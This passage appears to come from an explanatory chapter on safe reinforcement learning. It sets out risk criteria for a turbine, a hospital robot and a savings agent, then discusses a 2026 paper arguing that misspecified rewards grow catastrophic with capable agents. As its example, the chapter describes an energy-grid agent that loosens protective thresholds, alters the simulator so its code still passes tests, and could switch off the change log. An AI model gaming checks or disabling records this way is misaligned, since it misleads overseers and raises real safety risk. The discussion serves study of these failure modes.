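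**Does the limit apply to a step or to a run?** Suppose the hospital accepts a 1 percent chance of a minor collision in a shift of 10,000 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the limit per step is about one in a million. To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot meets this limit, the hospital would need about three million steps, or 300 shifts, without a collision. A more serious collision calls for a lower limit and more testing. The turbine runs for years, so a limit on its probability of failure has to state a period. For the savings, only the final amount matters if the family will not need the money earlier, so the agent has to track how much it still needs.

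These answers lead to different criteria:

| Task | What counts as danger | Criterion | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | humming above a set level | exclude actions after which the agent may be unable to avoid it | every step |
| Hospital robot | collisions, graded by severity | most deliveries within a probability limit for each grade | one shift |
| Savings | less than $100,000 at the end | expected wealth minus a penalty for the mean shortfall | ten years |

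The designer may need a different criterion if the facts change. If the family had borrowed the money it invested and the lender could demand repayment after a bad month, a loss along the way would matter too, and the designer would have to add a lower limit on wealth at each step.

### When the reward itself is wrong

A reward threshold can detect only what the reward function measures. If the designer has left something out or measured it badly, a disastrous transition can still have a high reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that such errors become catastrophic when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes.

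One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens these limits, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Its reward improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows, so a threshold $\tau$ on the reward would flag none of these steps.

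In their general argument, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that knows nothing about its environment or what people want will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Let $V_0$ be the best expected value, by the designer's true preferences, that an agent can achieve without any knowledge, and $\bar V$ the best it can achieve by pursuing a goal unrelated to those preferences. They assume that $\bar V$ is much lower than $V_0$, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

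They then ask how much information about the designer's preferences a reward function must contain to keep a capable agent above that threshold. Their lower bound, in bits, is

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated goal, and $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are.

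For example, if $V^\dagger=0.5$ and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, when $p$ is one in a million, and about 290 megabytes when $p$ is one in a billion. Designers can supply that much data. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The formula gives such a figure only if $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is astronomically small. The conclusion that a safe reward function is out of reach therefore depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

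The bound also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one explosion is bad doesn't help the agent judge the next. A second theorem covers agents that can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and $p$ becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this probability can still be tiny. But if one group is "the plant is intact and idle", and a capable agent can reach it 90 percent of the time, the bound in the example above drops to 2.6 bits. When the bound is low, the theorem no longer rules out that a safe reward function is easy to write, but it doesn't prove it either.

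The three examples also differ from the energy grid in where the danger comes from. In the setting of Marklund and colleagues, random behaviour is safe and competence is dangerous, whereas a turbine or helicopter needs a competent controller to avoid the accidents that random behaviour can cause. The turbine controller can only raise, lower or maintain the fuel flow, so it cannot rewrite its sensors or its tests. Its designer mainly has to worry about a poorly chosen formula for humming and power. The objection becomes stronger as an agent gains more ways to affect how its performance is measured.

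Event labels correct for some errors in the reward, because they don't depend on its zero point or on what else the agent earns in the same step. In the energy grid, a label for changes to the protective thresholds would flag the agent's first dangerous step.

But somebody has to think of that label. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually correct any single failure after identifying it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Their argument also applies to a list of penalized events, because the penalty is part of the reward function. The label also depends on a record of changes. If the agent maintains the software that keeps this record, it may be able to switch the recording off as easily as it altered the simulator.

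Event labels also do not correct the rest of the reward. A hospital robot that never touches anyone may still block a fire exit because this shortens its route. A label for blocked exits would fix that problem but not other unlabeled ones.

Marklund and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the risk without a complete list. The first is to limit how strongly the agent optimises, for example by keeping it close to an existing policy or by ending training early. They prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about the designer's preferences can then produce better results than none, though the agent may miss the best solutions. The second is to keep updating the objective while people observe the agent and answer its questions. A designer can then add an event to the list after a near miss, but for the most serious events, the first occurrence may already be a disaster.
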